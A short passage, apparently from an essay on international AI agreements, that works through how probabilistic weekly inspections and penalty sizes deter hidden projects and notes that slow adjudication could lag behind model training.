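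Inspections can deter cheating without catching every breach. If each weekly inspection had an independent 10% chance of finding a hidden project, 13 weeks of inspections would find it about 75% of the time (1 − 0.9¹³). In the prisoner's dilemma above, the penalty would then have to exceed about 1.3 to make cheating unprofitable, compared with 1 if inspectors caught every case. Weak inspections can therefore be enough if the countries involved agree to impose heavy penalties.

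Rulings would also have to keep up with the research. If a company broke a 60-day waiting period on the first day and an adjudicator took 90 days to decide the case, the ruling would come a month after the period ended. By then, the company might already have trained the next model.
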